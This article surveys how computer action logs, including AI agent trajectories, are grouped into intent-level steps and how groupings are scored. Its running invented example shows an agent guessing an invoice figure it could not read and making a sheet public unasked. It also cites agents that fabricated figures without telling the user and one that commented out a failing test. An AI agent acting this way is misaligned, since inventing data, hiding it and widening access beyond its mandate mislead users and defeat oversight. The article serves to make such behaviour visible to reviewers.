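# Grouping computer action logs into intent-level steps

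## What a computer action log records

A computer action log is an ordered record of what a person or program did on a computer. Each entry, called an event, records one action, such as a click, a keystroke or a command, with its time and some context. Companies keep these logs to study how office work gets done, and researchers keep them to study how people use software. Language models now also operate computers as agents, repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out and looking at the result, and the log is the main evidence of what they did. Action logs are long. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) recorded sixteen people doing everyday tasks such as editing documents and browsing the web, and collected 158,325 events in 40.4 hours, or nearly 4,000 an hour.

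The usual approach is to divide the log into steps, each a group of events with one immediate purpose, and to label each step with a few words stating that purpose. Several steps together serve a larger objective, called a task. A program's ability to infer steps depends first on the log's contents, which vary considerably between recorders.

### An invented example

Suppose someone tells an agent, "Put the totals of the two invoices in my mail into the budget sheet and tell Dana." The agent's log, invented for illustration, has 14 events.

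| No. | Where | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail | Click search |
| 2 | Mail | Type "invoice" |
| 3 | Mail | Open message A |
| 4 | Mail | Download its file |
| 5 | Terminal | Extract the text |
| 6 | Sheet | Open it |
| 7 | Sheet | Type 1200 |
| 8 | Mail | Open message B |
| 9 | Mail | Download its file |
| 10 | Terminal | Extraction fails |
| 11 | Sheet | Type 950, a guess |
| 12 | Sheet | An API call opens the sheet to anyone with the link |
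| 13 | Mail | Write to Dana |
| 14 | Mail | Send |

A real log would record the characters 950 and the cell that received them, but not that the value was a guess. A reader would have to infer that from the failed extraction just before it.

### Mouse, keyboard and screen

The lowest layer consists of signals from the mouse and keyboard. The A11y-CUA recorder registers clicks, scrolls, drags, key presses and key combinations. It leaves out key releases and drags shorter than six pixels, and it keeps only about two cursor positions a second. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026), a system that teaches agents from human demonstrations, records finer detail, including separate button-down and button-up signals, dense cursor movement and video at 30 frames a second. In both, the raw mouse or keyboard signal is a position or a key, so working out that the click in event 1 hit the search box takes a further step,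 called grounding.

Many applications describe their buttons, fields and menus in an accessibility tree, a structure meant for screen readers, and a recorder can look up the element under the cursor there. The Linux collector in *Work2Skill* (2026), which turns recordings of human work into reusable skills for agents, by default copies the tree only every two seconds, and only up to six levels deep and 400 elements. A click may therefore be matched to a slightly old description, and applications with poor accessibility support provide few descriptions or none. For web pages, the operating system exposes the browser's tabs and address bar but not changes inside the page, so Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues added a browser extension to report those changes.

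A keypress can be ambiguous even when the recorder has tied it to an element. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that Shift+H types a capital H in a text field but jumps to a heading when a screen reader is active.

Screenshots fill some of these gaps because they show whatever was visible, whether or not the application described it. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), which tests whether models understand changes on a desktop, pairs input events with one frame from before and one from after, taken from a ten-frames-per-second recording. Such a pair shows that something changed, but the cause has to be inferred. It also covers only what was on the screen, and event 12 could happen without any visible change.

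An agent that works through the screen issues much the same events as a person. The action list of *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a model for operating computers, has clicks, drags, scrolls and typing, plus a few control actions for requesting a new screenshot, waiting, asking the user something and ending the run. But agents' events are coarser. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, gave the same 16 work tasks to people and to agents. The agents' logs averaged 33.8 events and the people's 981.1, even after a clean-up had removed 83% of the people's raw events. A person's typing event might hold a short phrase, while an agent's might hold an entire file, so event counts are a poor measure of who did more.

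### Calls, commands and files

Agents often act without using the screen. Wang and colleagues measured a program-use rate of 93.8% across tasks that included slide-making and logo design. Such agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests that specify a function and its arguments. The harness, the program around the model, executes these calls. An API call like event 12 goes directly to an application's programming interface, without using a window or button.

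A trajectory is the log of one agent run, together with what the agent saw and wrote during it. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) proposes a database that would store each trajectory with the model and settings that produced it and measurements of how the system ran. When an agent hands work to sub-agents, the record branches into a tree. Formats differ between agent frameworks. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) lists structured tool calls, dialogue messages, reasoning traces and memory records among the forms that one interaction may take. Runs can also be long; for example, an agent processing a loan application with many documents might make hundreds of API calls, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026).

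A trajectory typically holds a shell command's text, its output and its exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. None of these establishes what the command did to the machine. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the description of one shell tool, which includes a notice that the harness does not track which files a command touched. In the controlled cases of *Before the First Edit?* (2026), one command exited with an error code but still changed a file, and another exited with a success code but changed nothing.

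Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, describe an agent that must make failing tests pass and runs a command that comments out line 22 of the test file. The agent may be exploring, or it may be disabling a check that its code cannot pass, and the command would look the same in either case. Their harness therefore fingerprints the workspace files before and after every call and stores the differences, which show what changed but not why.

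The recorder in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant that runs on the user's machine, scans at most 20,000 files per comparison, takes no fingerprint of files above 512 MB and keeps 4 KB of each call's arguments. It flags the entry when it hits one of these limits. Any recorder of this type would miss event 12, which changes a permission on a remote server and no local files.

Another approach is to record activity at the level of the operating system. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) separates what an agent's software reported from what was observed on the machine, because a declared command does not prove that a process ran. Its portable recorder takes snapshots of running processes at intervals, so it can miss short-lived ones. In a test with processes that lived about 16 milliseconds, it caught 18 of 30 with snapshots every 20 milliseconds and none of 30 with snapshots every half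 second. It also receives notices of file changes, but these do not identify the process responsible. The recorder lengthened three test workloads, all heavy in file and process activity, by between 62% and 409%. It does not capture what a remote service does internally.

The log should also record the side effects of failed calls. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a summary of side effects with each tool call, since "failed" alone doesn't show which files and processes the call left behind for the next attempt.

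### A reference model for interface logs

*Process-related user interaction logs* (Abb and Rehse, 2024) presents a reference data model, a general template for logs of work in graphical interfaces, based on 27 publications and ten commercial tools. Six attributes recurred: the type of action, the element it acted on, that element's place in the interface (a cell in a worksheet in a workbook), the application, any value entered, and a timestamp. The commercial tools capture all six, though seven of the ten record the element's place only in screenshots.

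The model has nine components. Each event is an activity, determined by an action and a target object. The target belongs to a hierarchy of interface element, group of elements, application and system, and a user and a task supply context. In event 7, the action is text entry, the element is a cell, the group is a worksheet and the input value is 1200. Event 12 has no element or group, so its target would be the spreadsheet application as a whole. Only the activity and its name are required, and the timestamp can be omitted if something else determines the order of events.

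Abb and Rehse deliberately left out any built-in notion of a case. In an ordinary business event log, a case identifier such as an order number links all the events that concern one order. Grouping is a problem because most interface logs have no such identifier when the recorder writes them, so nothing in the raw data marks, for example, events 4 and 9 as parts of the same task.

Logs can also record actions at different levels of detail. Microsoft's Power Automate puts "launch web browser" next to single clicks in the same recording. In their worked example, Abb and Rehse kept passwords out of the log by recording a completed login form as a single event without reading its fields. Information missing from a log may therefore have been left out on purpose.

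### Cleaning, boundaries, tasks and labels

A program has to do four jobs to turn such a log into named steps. Software often does several of them in one pass, which makes them easy to confuse.

Cleaning removes, merges or splits raw events so that each resulting event is a sensible unit. Desktop-Delta Bench joins keystrokes that fall within one second into a single text entry; without such a rule, event 2 would be seven key presses. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), a study of agents that reproduce social-science results, splits chained shell commands into individual ones so that logs from different agents can be compared.

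Which log entries count as noise depends on the reader. *Discovering Executable Routine Specifications From User Interaction Logs* (Leno, Augusto and colleagues, 2021) includes a sample log in which someone copies student records from a spreadsheet into a web form, sets one student's status to "Domestic" and changes it to "International" three seconds later. Someone automating the task wants only the second entry, while someone who suspects that the form is confusing wants both. The choice of what to remove matters more in an agent's log, because a filter that drops failed commands would delete event 10, the only sign that the 950 had no source.

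Placing boundaries means deciding where one step ends and the next begins. In Leno and colleagues' sample log, the worker transferred the first student's record in 24 events, from a click on "New Record" to a click on "Submit". A human reader sees these boundaries immediately. But the worker paused for almost five minutes between the date of birth and the phone number, so a program that split the log at long pauses would split it partway through the record.

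Assigning events to tasks is a separate job from finding boundaries, because people and agents switch between tasks. If the agent had stopped between events 9 and 10 to answer an unrelated message, correct boundaries would separate the reply from the events around it, but they would not establish that events 9 and 10 belong to the same task. *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation* (de Leoni, Khan and Agostinelli, 2025) makes a similar separation for routines, the sequences that recur whenever the same work is done. Its formal definition first cuts the log into single executions and then sorts them by type. According to the paper, most earlier methods identify which actions belong to which type of routine but do not extract the individual executions.

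Labeling an event requires context beyond the event itself. *AgentLens* (2026), a tool for evaluating coding agents, labels reading a test file as exploration if the agent has not yet changed any code and as verification if it has. Different events can also need the same label, such as clicking "Save" and pressing Ctrl+S.

There is some evidence that dividing a log into steps causes more trouble than naming them. For their comparison of computer use, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues had a language model divide logs into stretches and name the method in each, such as "search" or "edit". They then inspected 136 mismatches with human annotation. The model had shifted a boundary in 38.2% of them, merged neighbouring stretches in 36.8%, and split a stretch in 18.4%. Only 6.6% had matching boundaries but a different name. The model chose from just 14 method names, which makes naming easier than it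 would be in free text. The researchers grant that many of the disputed divisions were reasonable, so the figures measure disagreement about grouping more than failure, but a better set of names would have removed very little of that disagreement.

### Seven steps or three

If a new step starts whenever the application changes, the invented log splits into seven steps: events 1–4 in mail, 5 in the terminal, 6–7 in the sheet, 8–9 in mail, 10 in the terminal, 11–12 in the sheet and 13–14 in mail. A program can do this without understanding the work. The labels would all be accurate but close to useless, since three of them would be "used mail".

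Grouping the events by purpose gives three or four steps. Events 1–7 enter the first total, events 8–11 enter the second, and events 13–14 inform Dana. Event 12 can stand alone as "share the sheet", which makes four steps, or it can join the message on the theory that Dana needs access, which makes three. The search in events 1 and 2 served both invoices, so placing it with the first is only a convention. The grouping by application puts event 12 in the same step as typing a number, and the three-step version puts it inside "tell Dana", so someone reading only the labels of either grouping could miss that the sheet became public.

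### Who needs the groups

Business software typically records that an employee created an order, but not how. To learn how the work gets done, process analysts study interface logs, a practice known as task mining. Automation builders need more than a label for each routine, because a software robot must be able to repeat it. Leno and colleagues extract where each value came from, where it went and how it changed. In one example, a worker copied a date as 11/04/1986 and the form stored it as 11-04-1986.

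Researchers need to group logged events to compare how people use a computer. For example, a blind person may press Tab six times to reach a button, while a sighted person moves the pointer to it. Their logs contain different events even though they did the same thing.

Users who check an agent have the least time and are looking for what they did not expect. One case in the study by Wang and colleagues resembles events 10 and 11. An agent that could not read scanned bills made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. The researchers' software also inferred steps from the agents' logs, and in cases like this its step labels often just restated the user's instruction, which here was to extract the data from the receipts.

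## What counts as one step

The seven-step and three-step groupings of the invoice log differ because the first divides the log where the application changes and the second where the purpose changes. Two other common criteria are a change in the state of a file or document and a recurring sequence of events.

### Four criteria

Grouping by application puts consecutive events in the same program into one step. This is easy to automate because most recorders store the application's name with each event, but the application is a weak sign of purpose. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, spliced together recordings of people doing different work tasks to test whether a program could separate the tasks. Of the pairs of tasks they mixed, 96.7% shared an application, and 70.4% still did after the researchers excluded browsers and operating-system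 utilities.

Grouping by change of state puts together the events that produce one result. Jiang and colleagues define a semantic action as a series of consecutive events that together make one meaningful change to an artifact, such as a document. Events 6 and 7 form one semantic action because together they put 1200 in the sheet. The program finds these actions by working backward through the log, since only later events can confirm that the artifact reached its new state. Deciding which changes are meaningful takes some judgment. Opening message A changes the screen but not the message, so it is reasonable to treat it as part of getting the file. A program that relies on screenshots to detect changes could miss event 12.

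Grouping by immediate goal comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by a step. Jiang and colleagues' next unit up, the activity, contains the semantic actions that one local objective explains. It begins when the actor adopts the objective and ends when the actor achieves, abandons or replaces it. To find activities, the program reads forward, because the context before a boundary signals that a new objective has begun. Grouping this way is difficult because the log doesn't record goals.

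Grouping by recurring pattern treats a repeated sequence of events as a unit. Jiang and colleagues accept a repeated procedure only if the log has at least two aligned occurrences that differ mainly in the item involved. Events 3–7 and 8–11 nearly qualify because both open a message, download its file, run an extraction and type a figure, but the second sequence has no event that opens the sheet.

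| Criterion | Resulting groups of events |
|---|---|
| Same application | 1–4, 5, 6–7, 8–9, 10, 11–12, 13–14 |
| One change of state | 1–4, 5, 6–7, 8–9, 10–11, 12, 13–14 |
| One immediate goal | 1–7, 8–11, 12, 13–14 |
| Recurring pattern | 3–7, 8–11 (the other five events match nothing) |

Only the boundary between events 7 and 8 appears in all four rows. The application and state criteria both produce seven steps, but they divide the most important part of the log differently. The application criterion makes the failed extraction its own step and groups the guess with the permission change. The state criterion groups the failed extraction with the guess, because the extraction has no result of its own, and makes the permission change a separate step. The pattern criterion pairs event 10 with event 5 because both are extractions, although only one succeeded.

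### Task analysis and GOMS

An "immediate" goal implies others that are less immediate. Typing 1200 fills a cell, filling the cell records an invoice, and recording the invoice updates the budget. Ergonomists have long drawn such hierarchies with a method called hierarchical task analysis. Stanton's *Hierarchical task analysis* (2006) traces the method back to efforts to work out what training a job required.

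The analyst divides the overall goal into subgoals. In *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, Annett describes the basic unit as an operation. A goal specifies it, an input activates it, an action attains it and feedback ends it. In event 5, the goal is to get the text of the first invoice, the input is the downloaded file, the action is the extraction command and the feedback is the text. In event 10, the feedback is an error, so the operation does not reach its goal.

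A hierarchy of goals does not specify the order of work, so the analyst adds plans, which describe the order, conditions and repetitions. The plan for the invented task might be to find the invoices, enter the total from each, and then write to Dana.

The method also has rules for when to stop dividing a task. In Annett's version, the analyst continues until they find the source of a performance failure. The Usability Body of Knowledge, a reference site for practitioners, uses the P x C rule, which considers both the probability of inadequate performance and its cost. Under this rule, an operation needs no further division if people rarely get it wrong and their errors do little harm. The right level of detail depends on the purpose of the analysis, which the analyst defines at the start in AHRQ's *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a guide from the US agency for healthcare research.

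GOMS (goals, operators, methods and selection rules), which Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell developed for computer use, adds a choice between ways of reaching a goal. One method for finding the invoices is to use the search box, and another is to scroll through the inbox. A selection rule might be to search when the inbox is long. Operators are the elementary acts that make up a method. An early report on the approach, *Studies In The Psychology Of Computer Text Editing Systems*, has a section on the grain size of the model.

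The Keystroke-Level Model, a simplified form of GOMS, describes a task as one fixed sequence of small acts, such as key presses and mouse movements. It predicts how long a skilled user will take by adding up standard times for these acts. With the values in DePaul University's *Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis*, a person would need 4.45 seconds for events 1 and 2: 1.35 to prepare mentally, 1.1 to point at the search box, 0.2 to click, 0.4 to move a hand to the keyboard and 1.4 to type seven letters. The preparation time suggests that a pause may mark the start of a step, but an agent may pause before every event because it has to generate each action before taking it. The model also doesn't explain where goals come from. University of Auckland's *Physical and device models*, a set of lecture slides, separates acquiring a task from executing it and limits the model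 to execution.

Researchers usually build these hierarchies from the top down for a task they already know. Grouping a log goes the other way, from events to goals. An analyst who started from the user's request would notice that event 12 doesn't fit anywhere, but a program that starts from the events has to put it somewhere and may assign it a purpose that sounds legitimate.

### How people divide what they watch

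Psychologists have studied the same problem by asking people to watch films of everyday activity and press a button whenever they think one event has ended and another has begun. In experiments by Jeffrey Zacks, Barbara Tversky and their colleagues, viewers divided the same film twice, once into the smallest units they saw and once into the largest, and the small units tended to cluster inside the large ones. Viewers named the object when describing large units and what the actor did to it when describing small ones, a pattern that would suit labeling logs at two levels of detail.

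The nesting of small units within large ones follows goals. In *Age Differences in the Perception of Goal Structure in Everyday Activity*, Kurby and Zacks (2019) analyzed how 63 people divided and described films of someone pitching a tent, planting window boxes and doing laundry. People mentioned higher-level goals more often when describing large units, and lower-level goals more often when describing small ones. Both effects were stronger in students than in adults with an average age of 77, so even attentive observers differ in how much goal structure they pick out.

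Kurby and Zacks coded the films with a scheme that also identifies the "crux", the action that completes a higher-level goal. The crux of putting milk on cereal is pouring the milk, not removing the cap. In the invoice log, event 7 is the crux of entering the first total. Event 11 looks like the crux of entering the second, so a reader who checks only whether each step reached its crux would see nothing wrong.

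In *People can reliably detect action changes and goal changes during naturalistic perception* (Su and Swallow, 2024), 135 untrained viewers watched films of a person tidying an office and a person doing laundry. Some marked changes of action, others marked changes of goal, and everyone also marked events without being given a definition of "event". They marked about 18 action changes, 4 goal changes and 5.5 event boundaries a minute. Viewers agreed far more on where boundaries were likely than on how many there were. Their button presses clustered 1.4 to 2.9 times as strongly as random presses would have, but the standard deviation of the number of event boundaries per person was nearly as large as the mean.

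According to event segmentation theory, a viewer keeps a mental model of the current event and uses it to predict what comes next. When the predictions become poor enough, the viewer experiences a boundary and updates the model. *Organisation of event files* gives the example of making tea, which can be one event or several smaller ones, such as opening a cupboard and taking out a cup, depending on the viewer's interest. Under the theory, someone reading the invoice log should feel a boundary at event 12, because nothing in the request makes a permission change likely.

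People perceive boundaries even when a change is predictable, according to *A partially nested cortical hierarchy of neural states underlies event segmentation*, so prediction failure does not explain every boundary. For example, anyone who knows that there are two invoices expects the agent to return to the mail after the first, but would still start a new step at that point (event 8). Some researchers have proposed that anticipating a change can itself create a boundary, according to *Development of Event Segmentation in Language and Cognition*.

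It is also difficult to separate the effect of goals from the effect of movement. In *The shape of action* (2011), Hard, Recchia and Tversky had people look through films as slideshows. Physical change from slide to slide peaked at the boundaries, and was greater at boundaries between higher-level units. Su and Swallow found that changes of action and goal were associated with event boundaries even after they accounted for visual change and for contact with objects. In a film, reaching a goal usually coincides with a visible change, because completing something tends to move something. In agents' logs, the two can occur separately. Event 10 ends an attempt without changing anything, and event 12 changes something important, perhaps without any movement on the screen. Findings about films may therefore apply poorly to those events.

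### The four levels of MAP

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues avoid choosing a single level. Their scheme, MAP (Multi-level Action Parsing), labels each event at four linked levels. Event 1 would look like this:

| Level | What it describes | Event 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | The physical input | Primary click |
| Function and consequence | What the input did, to which element, and what changed | Select the search box; the search box gains focus |
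| Method | The procedure, the item and the kind of application | Search for invoices in an email client |
| Goal | The task-level outcome | Enter the invoice totals in the budget |

Fixed rules assign the operation and the function. A language model chooses the rest from set lists, except for the names of specific items and the goals, which it writes freely. The lists make it possible to count the same method across people. For example, three screen reader users converted a spreadsheet file to another format by the same method but with very different operations, taking 42, 70 and 100 actions. The fastest opened the Save As window with one key, and the slowest moved through the menu item by item.

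Of the four, a method is closest to a step. MAP's rules combine the goal criterion with the application criterion, so a new method begins when the objective, the completed outcome, or the active application or web page changes. Retries, corrections, checks and pauses do not begin a new method. In the invoice log, the change of application happens to separate the failed extraction from the guess. If three more extraction commands had failed in the same terminal, all four failures would have shared one method label.

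Event 12 is an API call, so it does not fit MAP's lowest level, where the operations are mouse and keyboard inputs. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues designed the vocabulary for desktop interfaces and expect other settings to need new labels. They propose to keep the linked levels in those settings, which would still let a reader see what a method consisted of.

### Three senses of intent

A label such as "share the sheet with Dana" attributes an intent to the user, and "intent" can mean at least three things that a grouping program can easily confuse.

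An actor's intent is the goal that actually guided the action. Su and Swallow define a goal as the desired outcome of an action or sequence of actions, and distinguish it from broader motives, such as regaining energy by drinking coffee. For an AI agent, the counterpart is whatever in the model's computation led to the action. A log contains neither the person's goal nor the model's computation. Jiang and colleagues note that a recording shows the path a person took but does not directly reveal the goals behind it.

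The log includes anything the actor said. For example, the agent might have written "Giving Dana access" before event 12. That statement is evidence of what the agent intended, but it could be mistaken, incomplete or false. The user's original instruction is different because it expresses what the user wanted rather than what the agent intended.

An observer can infer an agent's purpose from the effects of its actions, even if the agent never states it. The sheet became readable by anyone with the link, and a message to Dana followed, so an observer may conclude that the purpose was to give Dana access. But the effects fit other explanations equally well, such as the agent needing a link for some other program or applying a habitual setting without regard to Dana. MAP's labels depend on this kind of inference because its language model does not receive the task description, the outcome or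 any screenshots.

What observers hear affects what they infer about an action. *Affordance Matching Predictively Shapes the Perceptual Representation of Others’ Ongoing Actions* describes experiments in which an actor said "I'll take it" or "I'll leave it" and then began to reach for an object or draw back. The hand vanished partway, and participants marked where they had last seen it. They placed it closer to the object if the actor had said "I'll take it". McDonough (2025) found that knowing a person's higher-level goal similarly affects both what smaller actions observers expect from the person and how they see those actions. *Perceptual teleology* reports that expectations of efficiency also distort how people see a reach, so that a needless arc over empty space should look flatter than it was.

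These experiments concern brief hand movements, and reading a log is slower and more deliberate. Still, they give a reason to keep the agent's stated purpose separate from the inferred one. A grouping program that reads "Giving Dana access" and then labels event 12 "give Dana access" has not confirmed that this was the event's purpose.

### Hard cases

The search in events 1 and 2 serves both invoices. Its immediate purpose is to find them, so it is its own step under the definition. Assigning it to a goal is harder, because MAP requires each method to belong to exactly one goal and each goal to cover an unbroken stretch. If the goals are "enter the first total" and "enter the second total", the search has to go with the first. A broader goal, "enter both totals", can contain the search and both entries. A flat list has no level for a broader goal, so a program has to list the search separately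 or assign it by convention.

The failed extraction and the guess look like one step if the goal is "enter the second total", but a narrower goal separates them. The agent was trying to read the total from the invoice, and it abandoned that goal when the extraction failed. It then typed 950 just to have a number in the cell. Running a second extraction tool would have been a retry, since the goal would still have been to read the invoice. Under Jiang and colleagues' rule that an activity ends when the actor abandons its objective, the boundary belongs between events 10 and 11.

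Suppose the agent had also opened several mail folders after event 7, scrolled through them and left without using anything. Aimless exploration like this has no immediate goal that a label could state. "Looked through mail folders" is a better label than an invented purpose. It falls back on the application criterion, which at least produces a true description. Jiang and colleagues found exploratory search in 87% of 38 recorded work sessions. They had a language model judge whether the log supported the start and end points their method gave to its groups. The approval rate was 79.0% in straightforward stretches, 60.2% in exploratory ones and 59.6% where people were correcting errors.

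An abandoned goal raises the opposite problem, because the agent had a purpose but nothing came of it. Suppose the agent began a message asking the sender of invoice B for a readable copy, then deleted the draft. The mailbox would end up unchanged, so grouping by net change of state would produce no step. The goal criterion produces one that ends in abandonment. A user would want to see it, because it shows that the agent had a better option than guessing and dropped it.

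Event 12 has an immediate purpose only in the sense that it makes the sheet readable by link. Nobody asked for that, and its larger goal has to be inferred. Placing it under "tell Dana" treats one plausible inference as established, whereas the log does support keeping it as a separate step labeled by its effect.

### Whether a grouping can be correct

These cases suggest an argument that no grouping of a log is the correct one:

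1. A step is a group of events that serve one immediate purpose.
2. An event usually serves several purposes at once, some nested inside others.
3. Nothing in the log determines which of those purposes counts as the immediate one.
4. Even with the level fixed, some events fit equally well on either side of a boundary.
5. So a log has more than one acceptable grouping, and none is correct independently of what someone wants it for.

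The best-supported claim is that purposes nest, with smaller ones inside larger ones. Viewers divide films into units within units, and both task analysis and GOMS depend on nesting. The claim that a log doesn't determine which level to use is also strong for ordinary recordings. An agent's log might include the agent's own list of steps, but that list would show the level the agent chose to report, and a reader could still need a different one.

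Some events could belong to either of two neighboring steps, but that does not make every division acceptable. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues give the case of a user who opens a Save As window and then changes the file's format. Opening the window could belong with the earlier work of opening the file or with the conversion. In films, one viewer may mark a new goal when an actor starts walking toward a box of cereal, and another when the actor touches it. *Episodes, events, and models* recounts an early hypothesis that boundaries range from sharp to fuzzy, which would explain how Su and Swallow's viewers could agree well above chance without agreeing exactly.

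A grouping can still be wrong. The label "read the second invoice's total" is false for events 8–11 whatever the grouping is for, because the agent never read that total. A grouping that joined the first extraction to the message to Dana would be useless to any plausible reader. Even a grouping whose labels are all true can fail for a particular use. "Tell Dana" may be an adequate label for events 12–14 if an analyst wants to know how much time people spend on correspondence, but it is a bad one for a user deciding whether to undo anything, because it leaves out event 12.

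The P x C rule from task analysis can help decide how finely to divide the log, and some parts can be divided more finely than others. For the user checking the agent, events 1–7 could be a single step, since the extraction worked and the figure has a source. Events 10, 11 and 12 should each be a separate step because they are a failure, an unsupported number and a change in who can read the budget. Someone building a software robot to enter invoices would instead want events 3–7 in full detail and event 12 left out.

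## How a grouping is scored

Researchers score an automatic grouping by comparing it with a reference grouping, which either comes from human annotators or follows from how the log was assembled. A log can have several acceptable groupings, so the score depends partly on which one is the reference. For the invoice log, the reference can be the four steps grouped by goal: events 1–7, 8–11, 12 and 13–14. Two groupings to score against it are the seven steps grouped by application and a three-step version that includes event 12, the sharing change, in "tell Dana".

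### Boundary precision, recall and F1

Most of these measures come from text segmentation, the task of dividing a document where its topic changes. The simplest one looks only at boundaries. Precision is the share of the program's boundaries that are also in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's boundaries that the program found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

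The reference has boundaries after events 7, 11 and 12. The application grouping has six boundaries, after events 4, 5, 7, 9, 10 and 12, and two of them match the reference. Its precision is 2/6 = 0.33, its recall is 2/3 = 0.67, and its F1 is 0.44. The three-step grouping has boundaries after events 7 and 11, both correct, so it has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.80.

F1 treats a near miss the same as any other wrong boundary. If a program found the other two boundaries but put the first one after event 8 instead of event 7, its F1 would be 0.67, the same as if it had put that boundary after event 3, in the middle of the work on the first invoice. *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation* (Pevzner and Hearst, 2002) notes that how much a near miss matters depends on the use. A boundary a few sentences off is tolerable when searching for a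 passage but not when separating news stories.

### Pk and WindowDiff

Pk gives partial credit for near misses. It takes pairs of events that are k positions apart and checks, for each pair, whether the two groupings agree that the events belong to the same step or to different steps. With n events there are n − k such pairs, or windows:

Pk = (windows where the groupings disagree) / (n − k)

The usual k is half the average length of a reference step. Here that is 1.75, which rounds to 2, so there are 12 windows. The first pairs events 1 and 3, and the last pairs events 12 and 14. A perfect score is 0. The application grouping differs from the reference in the windows that start at events 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9, so its Pk is 5/12 = 0.42. The three-step grouping differs only in the last window, so its Pk is 0.08. The boundary that was one event late adds 2/12 = 0.17 to Pk, and the one misplaced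 after event 3 adds 0.33.

These numbers are hard to interpret on their own. A program that placed no boundaries in the invoice log would score 0.42, the same as the application grouping.

Pk also penalizes missing boundaries more than false ones. In simulations by Pevzner and Hearst with segments of 20 to 30 units, leaving out half of the boundaries gave a Pk of 0.245, while adding a false boundary to half of the segments gave 0.128. They consider this a flaw, but it might be reasonable for a user checking an agent, because an extra boundary only makes the list longer, while a missing one can hide an event.

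But the penalty is smaller when the step is short. The three-step grouping misses the boundary after event 12, and Pk counts one window as an error instead of the usual two. It counts no error in the window from event 11 to event 13 because the two ends are in different steps under both groupings. With k = 3, the three-step grouping would have a Pk of 0, a perfect score, even though it hides the permission change.

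WindowDiff, which Pevzner and Hearst proposed as a repair, counts the boundaries inside each window instead of comparing its ends:

WindowDiff = (windows where the numbers of boundaries differ) / (n − k)

The application grouping scores 6/12 = 0.50 and the three-step grouping 2/12 = 0.17. With k = 3, the three-step grouping scores 2/11 = 0.18, so the error still affects the score. In the simulations, missing and extra boundaries received nearly equal penalties, 0.245 and 0.240. WindowDiff still depends on a chosen window size, and it penalizes errors near the start and end of a sequence less than errors in the middle, as Fournier and Inkpen (2012) point out in *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement*.

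### The Adjusted Rand Index

All of the measures so far assume that a step or task occupies one unbroken stretch of the log. Interleaved work breaks that assumption. The Rand index avoids it by ignoring order and asking, for every pair of events in the log, whether the two groupings agree about putting them together. It needs four counts:

- N, the number of pairs in the log, which is n(n − 1)/2
- P, the pairs that the reference puts together
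- Q, the pairs that the program puts together
- T, the pairs that both put together

Rand = (N + 2T − P − Q) / N

Fourteen events make 91 pairs. The reference puts together 21 pairs in events 1–7, 6 in events 8–11, none in event 12 and 1 in events 13–14, so P = 28. The application grouping puts together 6 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 10 pairs. Nine of these are also together in the reference, and the exception is events 11 and 12. The Rand index is (91 + 18 − 28 − 10)/91 = 0.78, mostly because of the 62 pairs that neither grouping puts together, such as events 1 and 14.

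The adjusted version, from Hubert and Arabie (1985), in *Comparing partitions*, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It equals 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones:

Adjusted Rand = 2(NT − PQ) / (N(P + Q) − 2PQ)

For the application grouping, the score is 2(819 − 280)/(3458 − 560) = 1078/2898 = 0.37. For the three-step grouping, Q = 21 + 6 + 3 = 30 and T = 28, so the score is 2(2548 − 840)/(5278 − 1680) = 3416/3598 = 0.95.

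The adjusted Rand index is more useful than boundary F1 when a step is interrupted. If the agent spent two events on an unrelated message between events 9 and 10, a program that found every boundary but treated events 10 and 11 as a new step, instead of continuing the interrupted one, would have a boundary F1 of 1.00 and an adjusted Rand of 0.90. This is why Jiang and colleagues used the index to test whether their program could separate spliced recordings into tasks.

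The index is biased toward large groups. Warrens and van der Hoef (2019) show in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* that a group's influence grows roughly with the square of its size. In the invoice log, events 1–7 supply 21 of the reference's 28 pairs. Event 12 is alone in its step and supplies none, so it affects the score only through pairs that a program wrongly forms between it and other events. The three-step grouping contains only two such pairs.

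### All events count alike

The table also includes the seven-step grouping by change of state and a grouping that joins the two invoices into one long step but leaves event 12 on its own. Higher is better for F1 and adjusted Rand, and lower is better for Pk and WindowDiff.

| Grouping | F1 | Pk | WindowDiff | Adjusted Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By application (7 steps) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
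| By change of state (7 steps) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 1–11, 12, 13–14 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 1–7, 8–11, 12–14 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.95 |

The last grouping ties or wins on every measure, but it and the application grouping are the only ones that don't show the sharing change as a separate step. A user would probably be better served by the third grouping, which doesn't cleanly separate two similar pieces of data entry, or by the second, whose only fault is that its steps are too fine. The measures don't reflect this because they weigh all events equally, so opening the budget to anyone with the link counts as much as clicking the search box.

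Weighting the boundaries would change the ranking. If the boundaries on either side of event 12 counted five times as much as the one after event 7, the third grouping would have a recall of 10/11 = 0.91 and the last one 6/11 = 0.55. Someone would first have to judge which events are risky enough to deserve the extra weight, because a reference grouping doesn't include that information.

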